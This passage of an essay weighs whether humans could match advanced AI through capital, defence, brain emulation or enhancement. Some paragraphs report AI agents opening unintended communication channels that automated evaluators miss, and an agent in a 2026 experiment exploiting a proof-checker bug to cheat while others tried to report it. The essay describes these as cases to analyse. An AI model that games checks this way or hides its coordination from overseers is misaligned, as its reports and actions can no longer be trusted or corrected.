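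Fogelson and colleagues make a similar point about winner-take-all contests, such as a government contract for the best-performing model. The party with more compute can win every time by a margin too small to matter for any other purpose.

### Owning compute and controlling it

The argument so far assumes that AI systems control the resources they run on. People might instead own all of those resources, decide what the AI systems work on and take the profits. The capability gap could then widen enormously while humans kept power.

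In their essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect that if AI and robots could replace workers completely, inequality would grow without a natural limit unless governments redistributed wealth. In the past, machines needed workers, so a larger stock of machines tended to raise wages. With full replacement, income would go to the owners of capital instead. On this view, the important gap at maturity would be between people who own a lot of capital and people who own none. Fogelson and colleagues similarly conclude that where ever-higher performance is valuable, AI developers who own compute can entrench their lead and set the terms on which everyone else uses the technology.

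People might keep paying for some work because a human does it, as they do for live music, and wages would then keep some share of income. Governments could also tax capital, although owners might move it elsewhere. A deeper problem is that ownership is a legal claim, which has value only if somebody enforces it.

A child who inherits a shipping company cannot judge whether its managers are cheating her. Her ownership is still fairly safe, because auditors and judges are as capable as the managers and have their own reasons to uphold the law. If AI systems outclassed every human, people would have to rely on other AI systems as auditors and judges. Human ownership would then last only as long as enough of those systems supported it.

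Control can also fail without any change of ownership. Genewein and colleagues see a pattern in recent incidents in which groups of AI agents had goals, large amounts of compute and an automated evaluator of their progress. When standard approaches failed, the agents began to coordinate and try other methods, and could open communication channels that nobody had intended. An automated evaluator can miss such behaviour because its designers built it to assess the behaviour they expected. Genewein and colleagues therefore doubt that these incidents are isolated faults.

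AI systems might also police one another. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a group of agents had to prove hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered that a bug in the proof checker let it swap a problem for a trivial one, and the trick spread. Other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and started a boycott. The experimenters thought these whistleblowers could have contained the cheating if they had been able to sanction the cheaters or call in a human. This offers human owners some hope, but the experimenters could read everything the agents wrote, and owners of far more capable systems might not understand what they read.

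Competition could also push owners to give up control voluntarily. Genewein and colleagues cite the political scientist Allan Dafoe's argument that rivalry between groups favours those that adopt powerful technologies, whatever the effect on human welfare. An owner who insists on approving every decision will be slow and may lose customers or territory to a rival who lets AI systems decide. Humans would then still legally own the resources, but AI systems would decide how they were used.

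### Force and defence

If law failed, resources could decide the outcome by force, even after intelligence had stopped improving. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of battle in which every unit can fire at any enemy unit. A side's fighting strength is then

strength = effectiveness of each unit × (number of units)^2

The formula squares the number of units because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire more thinly. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs units nine times as effective to fight on equal terms. When soldiers can fight only one at a time, as at a narrow bridge, strength is proportional to numbers, and units three times as effective are enough. Tests against real battles have given mixed results, so the formula describes a tendency at most.

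The model implies that the gap in power can keep widening after the capability of each mind has frozen. A party that gains nothing from making its robots cleverer can still build more of them. AI systems that controlled most of the matter would have more robots, and if their designs were also better, humans could not make up the difference through skill. People with AI systems of their own have better prospects, because at maturity both sides' designs could be equally good and only the difference in numbers would remain.

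Defence can cancel very large advantages in resources. To break a well-designed code by brute force, an attacker must try keys one by one, and each extra bit in the key doubles the work. A defender can offset a 2 × 10^25-fold advantage in computing power by adding 84 bits. A classical computer that ran at 300 kelvins on the Sun's whole output and erased just one bit per guess would still need about 10^22 years to break a 256-bit key. A quantum computer would need far fewer steps, but doubling the key's length would restore the margin. The attacker would do better to steal the key or deceive someone who has it, and superior intelligence could help a great deal with either.

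Distance would protect defenders in space. An attacker has to carry or beam its energy across light years, while the defender draws on its own star. If an attacker controlled 1,000 stars but could deliver only 0.01% of their output to the target, the attack would have a tenth of one star's power. Humans who share a planet with AI systems would lack this protection and would depend on fortifications, the ability to retaliate, or allies among the AI systems.

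Fogelson and colleagues warn that attack and defence need not improve together. Finding software flaws slightly faster may help attackers, repairing them faster helps defenders, and more compute might favour either side. A party with a small share of the resources could remain safe if defence has the advantage, even while falling ever further behind in capability. But if attack has the advantage, humans would be safe only as long as the better-resourced side did not want to attack.

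## The case that enhanced or uploaded humans reach parity

Humans with unaltered brains stay at a fixed level of capability, whether AI systems reach a ceiling or keep improving as they gain resources. The gap could still close if people changed the hardware they think with. If a mind is a computation, it can run on any computer with enough speed and memory, just as the same chess program can run on a phone or a server. Engineers could then move a person's mind to the hardware that AI systems use, speed it up, copy it and improve it. In the model above, that person would gain access to the best available design and could use extra compute for their own thinking.

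### From a brain to a computer

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) begins his argument in *The Singularity* with three premises: the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate that machine, and a successful emulation would have human-level intelligence. He defines emulation as a simulation of the brain's internal processes close enough to reproduce roughly the same behaviour.

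Chalmers supports the first premise by noting that every organ of the body appears to consist of parts that follow physical laws. For the second, he argues that a computer could simulate microscopic physical processes to any desired accuracy, so it could simulate any machine made of them. The third follows almost by definition, because an emulation reproduces human behaviour and he measures intelligence by behaviour.

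The physicist Roger Penrose believes that no algorithm could reproduce human thought, because the brain relies on quantum processes that algorithms cannot capture. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build artificial systems that use the same processes. Human-level AI would therefore still be possible, but the case for uploading would be weaker, because an uploaded person would need special hardware instead of an ordinary computer. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block object that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Even if they are right, the emulation would be as capable as the person, though there would be good reason to doubt that the person had survived. Chalmers gives more weight to the possibility that something nonphysical helps to control the brain. He sees little evidence for this but does not consider the matter settled.

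Chalmers points out that beyond a certain point, improving an emulation makes it more faithful to the original person but not more intelligent. A perfect emulation of a mediocre chess player would play mediocre chess. Parity with advanced AI therefore requires steps beyond emulation.

Speed is the simplest advantage an uploaded person could have. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, and light is about three million times as fast, so a brain-sized computer could in principle pass signals between its parts far faster than a brain does. A person who thought a million times as fast would get through a year of thought in about 32 seconds. If her emulation were as energy-efficient as a brain, it would draw a million times as much power.

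Copying an uploaded person would multiply the work she could do, as it does for AI systems. But the copies would share her blind spots, so they would help less with a problem she could not solve.

Engineers might also modify an emulation to make it more intelligent. Chalmers considers the worry that the human mind sits at a local maximum, where every small change makes it worse even though much better designs exist elsewhere. He thinks this is unlikely, because a mind can vary in an enormous number of ways and designers can also leap to a distant design that looks better. A leap would be riskier for someone who wants to remain the same person, because the new mind might have little in common with the old one. Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, suggests that engineers could instead enhance emulations step by step into "enormous superintelligent human-derived minds", though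 his brief comment does not describe the steps.

Chalmers sees four possible outcomes for humans in a world with AI far above human level: extinction, isolation, inferiority or integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent too. He suspects that enhancing a biological brain would be only a first stage, because biological processing is slow and the brain's architecture may also impose limits. To match AI systems in the long run, people would "probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". One way to do this would be to freeze a brain, scan it layer by layer and load the results into a computer model. Another would use tiny devices that each learned to imitate one neuron and then replaced it, until a computer did all the brain's processing.

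### Universality

The physicist David Deutsch gives a more general reason to think that no AI could stay beyond human reach. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain can in principle run any program, so its hardware limits only its speed and memory, and technology can increase both. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he says, people can use the same technology to think just as fast.

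Computer scientists call a machine universal if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. No real machine has unlimited memory, but this often makes no practical difference. In Walker's dialogue *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker*, Deutsch says the computer he is speaking on differs from an ideal universal machine only because its memory is finite and it will eventually break down.

Deutsch also thinks that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces his reply to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains just as quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees. Deutsch replies that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If people lack something that no machine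 could supply, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and he considers that belief an appeal to the supernatural.

In the interview he also considers whether an ability such as mathematical insight might need a special part of the brain. Such a part could affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. An artificial device that worked out the same signals and chemical changes could do the same job, and surgeons could give it to someone who lacked that part.

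The reply to Rees is the weaker part of the argument. There could be an explanation that only a different kind of mind could hold, and it would not have to be supernatural. One participant in the forum discussion observes that people could not think of a concept their minds were unable to form. Never having encountered such a concept is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

Even if Deutsch is right about universality, differences in speed and memory may account for the whole gap between humans and AI. If two computers can run the same programs but one is a million times slower, a problem that takes the fast one a year takes the slow one a million years. Deutsch accepts that speed limits what anyone can do. He says that people could not solve many versions of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) within the age of the universe. Patel doubts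 that engineers could expand the speed and memory of human brains as easily as Deutsch assumes.

Others in the forum discussion argue that a limit on quantity can become a limit on understanding, because a person cannot grasp the whole of a theory that is too large to hold in memory. One participant says that in kindergarten he could have learned every operation of Boolean logic (rules for combining true and false statements), but he would have had no idea why he was doing it. When someone follows steps on paper that she cannot take in as a whole, the understanding belongs at most to the person and the paper together. But he accepts that if engineers slowly added hardware that worked seamlessly with his brain, it would become part of his mind and he could come to understand anything.

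So universality supports the case for parity for enhanced or uploaded humans, but not for people who keep their present brains. If Deutsch is right, more hardware could in principle remedy any intellectual deficit.

### Keeping pace and catching up later

Humans might keep pace with AI systems while AI designs are still improving, but even if they fall behind, they could catch up after those designs stop improving. Suppose AI designs improve for 50 years and then reach their limit, while human enhancement follows the same path at half the speed. In year 50, humans have the design that AI systems had in year 25, and the gap is at its widest. By year 100, humans have caught up.

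Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who write about the dangers of AI, argue in *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* that keeping pace is hopeless. They compare the attempt to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to compete with the Ford Model T. A cyborg horse could in principle match the fastest racing car, but engineers would build the fast car first, even if work on the horse had started up to 20 years before the first mass-market car.

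They are especially doubtful about brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine. A screen already delivers information in a form that the brain absorbs well. To do better, an interface would have to write new knowledge into a person's existing beliefs and skills, and nobody knows how the brain encodes them. If biologists began to decode that encoding, AI researchers might benefit from the partial results before the biologists finished.

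Yudkowsky and Soares also think that augmented humans would never match a superintelligence, because an AI could use the same techniques ten thousand times faster. This claim goes further than the horse analogy, which is about timing. It is plausible for people who keep a biological brain, but an uploaded person could run on the same hardware as the AI, so she need not be slower. Yudkowsky and Soares still support human augmentation, because more intelligent people might help humanity find a way out of the danger.

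Shulman also doubts that people could keep pace with advanced AI, and expects the available forms of enhancement to let them do so for a few weeks or months at most. Researchers would rapidly improve the artificial part of any human-AI combination while the brain stayed much the same, until the combination was in effect an AI system. He thinks slow human thought, rather than slow communication with machines, would hold people back. Genetic engineering would take decades to have an effect, because the children would have to grow up. Scientists working on emulation could use what they learned about parts of the brain to build AI before they had emulated any particular person.

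He is more hopeful about humans catching up, because he expects advanced AI to quickly develop technologies that might make it possible, such as whole brain emulation. He considers emulation a relatively promising project for early AI systems.

Whether enhanced or uploaded humans reach parity could depend on decisions people make while they are still ahead of AI. Shulman was replying to *We have to Upgrade*, a post by Jed McCaleb, who wants people to enhance themselves before they lose control of AI. In 2023 McCaleb guessed that useful upgrades were about 15 years away and that humans would keep control for about six more years. A commenter who had left a neuroscience doctorate put substantial enhancement 50 to 75 years away. These are personal guesses, and McCaleb attaches wide error margins to his. But if humans lose control first, whoever has it could stop them from catching up. Shulman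 therefore thinks early enhancement would mainly help people make better decisions at the start, for example so that they successfully align the first advanced AI systems with human aims.

### Chips in the brain

In *No Third AI Way*, the economist Robin Hanson calls it mostly a false hope that humans can keep their jobs by adding computer chips to their brains. Employers care whether ordinary brains still do some important task better than artificial hardware. If the hardware is better, it matters little whether it sits in a data centre or inside somebody's skull.

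Suppose an accountant has a chip that does all her calculations and makes all her judgements. Her employer could buy the same chip without her and save her salary. She keeps the job only if her brain still contributes something worth its cost. Hanson doubts it would, because factories can produce artificial hardware quickly, and in time that hardware could run much faster than a brain on much less energy. Humans grow slowly and are fragile and expensive. The one exception he allows is that governments could reserve certain jobs for humans, however much better the machines were, if they coordinated strongly enough across the world.

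This objection is strong against brain chips but weak against uploading. Emulations are among the machines Hanson expects to replace biological workers, and an uploaded accountant would have no biological brain to slow her down. A mind that started as a human might still cost more to run than one designed for the work.

### The overhead of a human plan

Evolution shaped human minds for life in small groups of foragers, not for proving theorems or running factories. A mind with that design may use compute on things that a purpose-built mind can leave out. Chalmers notes, for example, that simulating the microscopic physics of a whole brain would probably strain computing resources much more than other forms of AI. How serious this overhead is depends on whether it stays constant as minds grow.

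Some of an uploaded person's disadvantage relative to AI would matter less as her mind grew. She has to store her memories and preserve her character. If that takes one unit of compute, it uses a tenth of her capacity when she has ten units but only a millionth when she has a million.

Inefficient basic machinery would multiply the compute an emulation needs by a constant factor. If an emulation needed 1,000 times as much compute as a purpose-built AI system to do the same thinking, engineers could compensate by giving it 1,000 times as much. With equal compute, its disadvantage would depend on how much extra compute improves performance, as the table shows.

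| How capability responds to resources | AI-to-upload capability ratio, with equal resources and a 1,000-fold overhead |
|---|---|
| Saturated: more resources add nothing | 1 |
| Power law with exponent 0.1 | about 2 |
| Power law with exponent 0.5 | about 32 |
| Proportional | 1,000 |

The ratio doesn't grow over time in any of these cases, but even a fixed disadvantage can decide a contest. In chess, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. At that rate, a 1,000-fold overhead would lower a player's rating by about 726 points. A player that far behind an opponent would score between one and two points in a hundred games.

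A worse method would be a bigger disadvantage, because the disadvantage can grow with the size of the problem. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of 1,000 takes about 500 checks for someone who reads from the top and about 10 for someone who keeps halving the list. With a million names, the numbers are about 500,000 and 20, so the disadvantage grows from 50-fold to 25,000-fold.

A universal mind can remedy this by learning the better method. Its only remaining disadvantage is then the overhead of running that method on human machinery. With enough memory, one general-purpose computer can usually run another's programs with a slowdown that is constant or grows very slowly with the length of the job. An upload's overhead is therefore probably close to a constant factor, if she can adopt any method that AI systems use. But if she hands all her thinking to a purpose-built program, Hanson's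 question about the accountant applies to her too.

At maturity, engineers could also remove much of the overhead of simulating a brain. Instead of simulating every neuron, they could replace one part of the mind at a time with a simpler program that did the same job. Each replacement would make the person more efficient, though enough of them might leave little of her original mind.

Any remaining overhead would matter most under open competition. An employer who looked only at cost would choose an AI system even if it were only 5% cheaper. Small differences in growth also compound. If a population of purpose-built minds grew 1% a year faster than an equally large population of uploads, it would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 years. Such growth could not continue indefinitely, but the uploads might have lost most of the available resources by the time it ended. Secure property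 rights could prevent this by guaranteeing uploads a share that did not depend on their efficiency.

### The conditions for parity

Parity at maturity first requires a way to transfer or rebuild a human mind without its biological core and then improve it. Nobody can do this yet, but Bostrom's completion conjecture implies that people will eventually develop the technology if it is possible.

People would also need access to enhancement or uploading. If a thousand people uploaded themselves and nobody else could afford to, those thousand might match AI systems, while everyone else would stay as far behind AI as before and would also be behind the uploaded people.

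Unless capability saturates, uploaded people would also need resources comparable to those of AI systems, as in the model above. Without those resources, one upload might match one AI system of the same size while AI systems as a group stayed far ahead.

Finally, AI systems or their owners would have to allow humans to reach parity. Chalmers suggests that AI systems might enhance humans because people had designed them to value doing so. He also warns that AI systems above human level could be unwilling to create more intelligent successors, or prevent others from creating them. They might treat enhanced humans as potential rivals, or prefer to use the compute for something else.

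The share of resources humans would need for parity depends heavily on whether extra resources still increase capability. If emulations ran as efficiently as brains, eight billion of them would need about 160 gigawatts, which is less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. If capability saturates near that level, a civilisation that used the whole Sun could give every person parity with a tiny fraction of its energy. If capability instead keeps rising with resources, humans as a group would need roughly half of all resources to match AI systems as a group, and AI systems or their owners would have a much stronger reason to refuse permission.

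## How far brain emulation and cognitive enhancement have come

Uploading could bring humans to parity with AI if a mind is a computation, but nobody has yet completely emulated any animal's brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress in five species and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Brain-computer interfaces and embryo selection would enhance people who keep their biological brains, but the gains would probably be much smaller than those from uploading.

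### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs. An emulation must also produce those outputs through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary could at best simulate that person. If a friend asked it about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably make up a plausible answer. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

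The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a "minimal brain emulation". Such a model must cover nearly all of the brain's neurons, follow an accurate map of their connections and include different types of cell. It must also represent each neuron as at least a single point and run at the timescale on which neurons fire. A model could meet these requirements and still behave quite unlike the animal whose brain it emulates.

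To build an emulation, researchers need to record a living brain's activity, map its wiring and run a model that combines the two kinds of data. Mapping currently requires a dead brain. Technicians preserve it, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The finished map is called a connectome.

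### From worm to human

The table gives the state of the work in 2025, as Zanichelli and colleagues describe it.

| Species | Neurons | Recording of single neurons | Wiring map | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | about half of them | about ten complete maps | crawling towards a chemical |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 80% of the brain | whole brain photographed, corrections under way | single circuits, such as eye control |
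| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | large regions only | complete | whole brain, tested on feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | up to 1 million | 1 cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain | patches of cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 100 with one probe | 1 cubic millimetre, under 0.0001% of the brain | whole brain, with estimated wiring |

Small brains can be hard to record. The worm's head swings from side to side as it crawls, and its body twists into shapes that tracking software cannot follow. Microscopes that cover most of a young fish's brain take only about one picture a second, and a neuron can fire many times between pictures.

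Running a large model is less of an obstacle. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors, at roughly a hundredth of the speed of a real brain. However, Schons points out in *Building Brains on a Computer* that the researchers had to estimate the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. They also gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of connections.

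Estimates of the compute an emulation needs give a rough idea of the overhead of running a human mind on a computer. Schons puts a simple digital neuron at one to ten million operations a second, so a human brain would need roughly 10^17 to 10^18. Zanichelli and colleagues give about 10^19 in their web edition. Hutter cited estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 for the brain itself. An emulation might therefore need 10 to 10,000 times as much compute as the estimates Hutter cited, so the 1,000-fold overhead considered earlier is realistic for an early emulation.

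*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short project summary, concludes that the main barrier to brain emulation is a shortage of good experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. For example, neural networks trained on recordings from 284 worms could predict worm brain activity about 20 seconds ahead. Predicting nine times as far ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms, if the trend held.

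### What a connectome costs

Mapping the first worm connectome, published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At that price, a mouse connectome would cost $7 billion and a human one $8.6 trillion.

Cost estimates for mapping a mouse brain vary widely. A 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, put imaging at $200–300 million and human proofreading at a further $7–21 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues write that proofreading alone could cost more than $1 billion. Schons now thinks the whole project would take $100 million and five years, or about $1.40 per neuron. His estimate relies on three advances: a gel that swells brain tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can show its fine structure, proteins that give each neuron its own colour code, and PATHFINDER, an AI system from Google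 that traces neurons and corrects errors.

The project's summary forecasts a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030 and uses $100 billion as a benchmark for a human connectome. The forecast is optimistic, because the cost fell about 165-fold in the four decades after 1986 and would have to fall another 100-fold in five years. A sudden drop is possible because proofreading makes up most of the cost and AI is taking over that work. The PATHFINDER paper reports an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed, but on high-quality images, and others have yet to confirm the gain on different kinds of data.

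Imaging a human brain would be an industrial project even if proofreading cost nothing. A laboratory would need about 30,000 electron microscopes to finish in ten years. The uncompressed images would fill between one and three zettabytes, compared with an estimated 16 zettabytes of digital storage worldwide in 2025. Compression could shrink the images more than a hundredfold.

### A fly brain on a computer

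In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain, with about 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million connections taken from a connectome. Each digital neuron adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total, which decays over time, passes a threshold. Software had predicted from images of the brain which chemical each neuron releases, and the researchers used these predictions to decide whether each neuron excites or inhibits others.

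They adjusted only one number to fit the data, the strength of each connection, which was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar-sensing neurons at a particular rate made a neuron that extends the feeding tube fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They then activated or silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on real flies.

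The model got 91% of 164 predictions right, most of them about how flies feed and clean their antennae. It also led to the discovery that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding. Zanichelli and colleagues report these results. The colleagues include Shiu, who holds shares in Eon Systems, a company that works on brain emulation.

The model's neurons were silent until stimulated, but real neurons often fire spontaneously. It had no gap junctions, which are direct electrical links between cells, and almost none of the chemical signals that change how whole circuits behave. It also had no body and could not learn. The 91% accuracy comes mainly from two of the best-understood circuits in the fly, so accuracy elsewhere in the brain could be much lower.

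*Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) applied the 2024 model's settings, unchanged, to the wiring of a whole brain and nerve cord with 172,433 neurons. It then connected the resulting model to a simulated fly body through two fixed rules. One turned smells and approaching objects into signals from sensory neurons, and the other turned the firing of leg neurons into steps.

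The simulated fly had to find odor sources behind walls. Across nine arenas, it reached 95% of the 32 sources. When the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, but kept each neuron's number and type of connections, it reached 18%. When they replayed the original fly's leg commands with the senses switched off, it reached 2%. The shuffled brain used the same body and the same rules, so the comparison is good evidence that the fly's success depended largely on the real wiring.

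Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose roles biologists already knew, and only seven passed fully. Even the successes depended partly on the rules for the simulated body. Stronger signals to the legs on one side made the simulated fly turn away from that side, but a real fly turns towards it.

Other researchers train the model instead of running the wiring as it is. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the connectome as the architecture of a controller for a simulated body. Training can produce better movement, but it can also compensate for whatever the map lacks, so success is weaker evidence about the wiring. *The cyborg fly* (2026) cites another 2026 paper on whether a worm's brain could control a fly's body. If it could, skilful movement in a simulated fly would not show that the model had captured a fly's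 brain.

### Why wiring does not fix behaviour

A connectome shows which neurons connect and how many contacts they share, but not how strongly each contact acts or how easily each neuron fires. Two brains with identical wiring could therefore behave differently.

For example, one large neuron triggers a fly's escape jump by exciting a muscle neuron, but it makes only 13 of the chemical contacts on that neuron, about 0.5% of the total. In the model of Minnick and colleagues, the signal stopped there. In a real fly, gap junctions carry the signal across, but the connectome did not include them. When the researchers added a connection by hand to stand in for the gap junctions, the signal got through.

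Errors about a cell's type can matter just as much. In a real fly, any given odour activates only 5–10% of the cells in one part of the brain's smell-memory centre, but in the model it activated 68%. The software had labelled a cell that normally quiets this area as one that excites it, but the main cause was a different group of exciting cells. Getting a realistic response required cutting that group's output to 15% of its mapped strength.

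Chemical signals can also bypass the wiring. Biologists stimulated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how other neurons responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The signals often differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because worm neurons release more than 300 kinds of small signalling proteins, which can affect neurons that the releasing neuron does not touch.

Recordings of activity can supply some of the missing information, but different combinations of settings can produce the same recording. Experimenters can narrow the possibilities by switching individual neurons on and off in living animals. They cannot do this across a whole human brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues judge that recording every neuron in one will never be possible. Anyone building an emulation of a person would therefore have to infer how most of the person's neurons behave from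 the neurons' structure and chemistry. Researchers hope to learn the rules for this inference by studying small animals.

### Testing for a person's memories

An emulation of a person would also have to preserve what she had learned, and no experiment has shown that an emulation can do this even for a fly. Minnick and colleagues trained their simulated fly to avoid an odour by weakening certain connections when the odour appeared. But the fly learned this inside the simulation, and a test of preservation would start with a memory the living animal had formed.

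Researchers could train some flies to avoid one smell and others to avoid a different one, then map and emulate each fly's brain. If people who did not know the flies' histories could tell from the emulations which smell each fly had learned to avoid, the memories would have survived. Researchers could also test for individual habits, because even genetically identical flies can have a lasting preference for turning left or right. An emulation of a left-turning fly should also tend to turn left.

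Good guesses are hard to rule out when testing an emulation of a person, because a model trained on her letters and diaries might imitate her well enough to convince her family. Before the scan, she could give an independent examiner a sealed list of facts she had never recorded or told anyone else, along with questions about events she had forgotten. The emulation should recall roughly what she did and fail on the same questions. If it did no better than a model trained only on her records, there would be little reason to think it contained her memories.

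Passing would be strong evidence about memory, but the emulation might still reason or feel differently from her. Researchers would also want to compare its internal activity with recordings from her living brain, because similar behaviour can have different causes.

### Brain-computer interfaces

Neuralink's N1 brain implant reads signals through 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads. By 2025 three people with paralysis had used it for more than 4,900 hours, and Neuralink reported cursor control at up to 8 bits a second. At that rate, a user could choose one of 256 equally likely targets every second.

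That is already close to the ordinary pace of human action. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits a second. For example, a very fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because the preceding text makes it fairly predictable.

The two figures come from different tasks, so the comparison is rough. But if it is approximately right, a faster link would do far more for people who cannot move or speak than for anyone else. A healthy user with a link of 1,000 bits a second would still make deliberate choices at only about ten bits a second. This supports Shulman's view that slow thought, not slow communication with machines, would hold people back.

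The estimate covers what people do, but the brain handles far more information internally. A future interface might draw on activity that never reaches speech or movement. To do better than a screen, it would also have to write to the brain. Existing methods of stimulating a living human brain affect large groups of neurons at once. Biologists can control single neurons in animals with light, but the technique requires genetic changes to the cells, and doctors cannot yet use it that way in people. Uploading would be a simpler way past the limit, since an uploaded person running 1,000 times as fast could act at about 10,000 bits a second.

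### Embryo selection

Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest predicted score for some trait. For IQ, a standard calculation from genetics gives the expected gain over choosing at random:

expected gain = i × 15 × √(s/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and s is the share of the population's variation in IQ that the genetic test can predict. The formula divides s by two because siblings vary less than strangers do. i is how many standard deviations the best embryo tends to be above the average of the embryos, about 1.54 for ten embryos and 2.51 for a hundred. The results below are calculations, not measurements of children.

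| Share of variation the test predicts | Best of 10 embryos | Best of 100 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 4 points | about 6 points |
| 20% | about 7 points | about 12 points |
| 50% | about 12 points | about 19 points |

A tenfold increase in embryos raises the gain by only about 60%. The formula also assumes that every embryo could lead to a birth, that the effects of genes simply add up, and that the test works as well between siblings as in the general population. Tests often do worse between siblings because they partly detect the advantage of growing up in a particular family. The real gain would probably be smaller than the table suggests.

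Embryo selection would also take effect slowly. A child conceived in 2026 would be unlikely to begin a research career before about 2050. If AI algorithms kept becoming three times as efficient each year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues estimate, they would be about 240 times as efficient by the child's fifth birthday. Five generations of selection might add up to 60 points under the most generous assumptions in the first column, but would take about 125 years. If scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from embryo cells, they could run several rounds of selection in the laboratory before a birth, though the child would still have to grow up.

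### Order, timing and the long run

On current evidence, AI far above human level is likely to arrive before the first human brain emulation. The brain emulation team thinks that emulations of insects and small fish could arrive within a decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Schons expects the first human emulation to take a few decades. AI could speed up this work, as it already has with tracing neurons, but researchers would still need experiments on living brains to find out which details matter.

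The delay affects who will control access to uploading, but it has little bearing on what engineers could do at technological maturity. A price of trillions of dollars reflects today's microscopes and labour, and progress on the worm has been slow because a moving animal is hard to film, but neither problem is imposed by the laws of physics. The failures in the fly models are more informative, and several had identifiable causes, such as a missing electrical link or a mislabelled cell, that better measurements could correct.

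Brain emulation would face a more lasting obstacle if a neuron's structure and chemistry did not determine its behaviour closely enough. Even a very detailed scan of a dead brain would then be insufficient. Engineers might have to measure each neuron while the person was alive, perhaps with tiny devices like those in Chalmers's account of gradual replacement. Nobody knows how to build such devices or fit billions of them into a working brain, and present experiments cannot settle whether it is possible.

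## Whether extra intelligence stops mattering in strategic contests

Uploading may come late or never, and some people would refuse it. People who kept unaltered brains would have to deal with AI systems far more capable than themselves, but how much this harmed them would depend on the contests they faced. Nobody, however intelligent, can beat a careful ten-year-old at tic-tac-toe. If the important contests between humans and AI systems were like that, most of the AI systems' advantage would be surplus intelligence, meaning intelligence beyond what the best possible result requires. Even a very wide capability gap might then do humans little harm.

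### Solved games

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the basic result in 1913. It covers games in which two players take turns, both see the whole board, chance plays no part and play must end after a limited number of moves. In any such game, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. The usual proof works backwards from the final positions, each of which is a win, a loss or a draw. One move before the end, the player to move picks the best final position within reach, so the earlier position has the same value as the one picked. Repeating this step gives the value of the starting position.

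If the starting position is a draw, a player who knows the right moves cannot lose to anyone. Games with hidden information or chance offer a similar guarantee, but only on average. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where nobody can exploit a player who picks each option at random with equal probability. A person can do this by rolling a die, and she will break even in the long run even against an opponent that knows her method. The guarantee holds only when one side's gain is the other's loss and there are just two sides, since two of three players can gang up on the third.

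Finding the right moves can be very hard. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, and Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues needed 18 years to prove that it is a draw with perfect play (*Checkers is solved*, 2007). They started from the end of the game, using computers to work out the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, for a total of 39 trillion positions. Other programs searched forwards from the start of the game until they reached positions in this database. To show that a player can avoid losing, these programs had to find only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves, so they could skip most positions and finish in roughly 10^14 steps.

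The finished program will never lose a game of checkers, whichever side it plays. But it may not be able to win if its opponent blunders, because the proof only required it to avoid losing.

A proof that a safe strategy exists is also of little use to a player who cannot find it. Mathematicians know that the first player can always force a win at Hex, but nobody knows the winning moves for large boards.

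### A ceiling on ratings

In a game that is a draw, perfect play has a finite Elo rating as long as weaker players sometimes manage to draw against it. Suppose that a player draws a share d of her games against a perfect opponent and loses the rest. A draw counts as half a point, so she averages d/2 points a game and her opponent averages 1 - d/2. On the Elo scale, the ratio of the two scores is 10^(difference/400), which gives:

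rating difference = 400 × log10((1 - d/2)/(d/2))

| Share of games drawn against perfect play | Lead of perfect play in rating |
|---|---|
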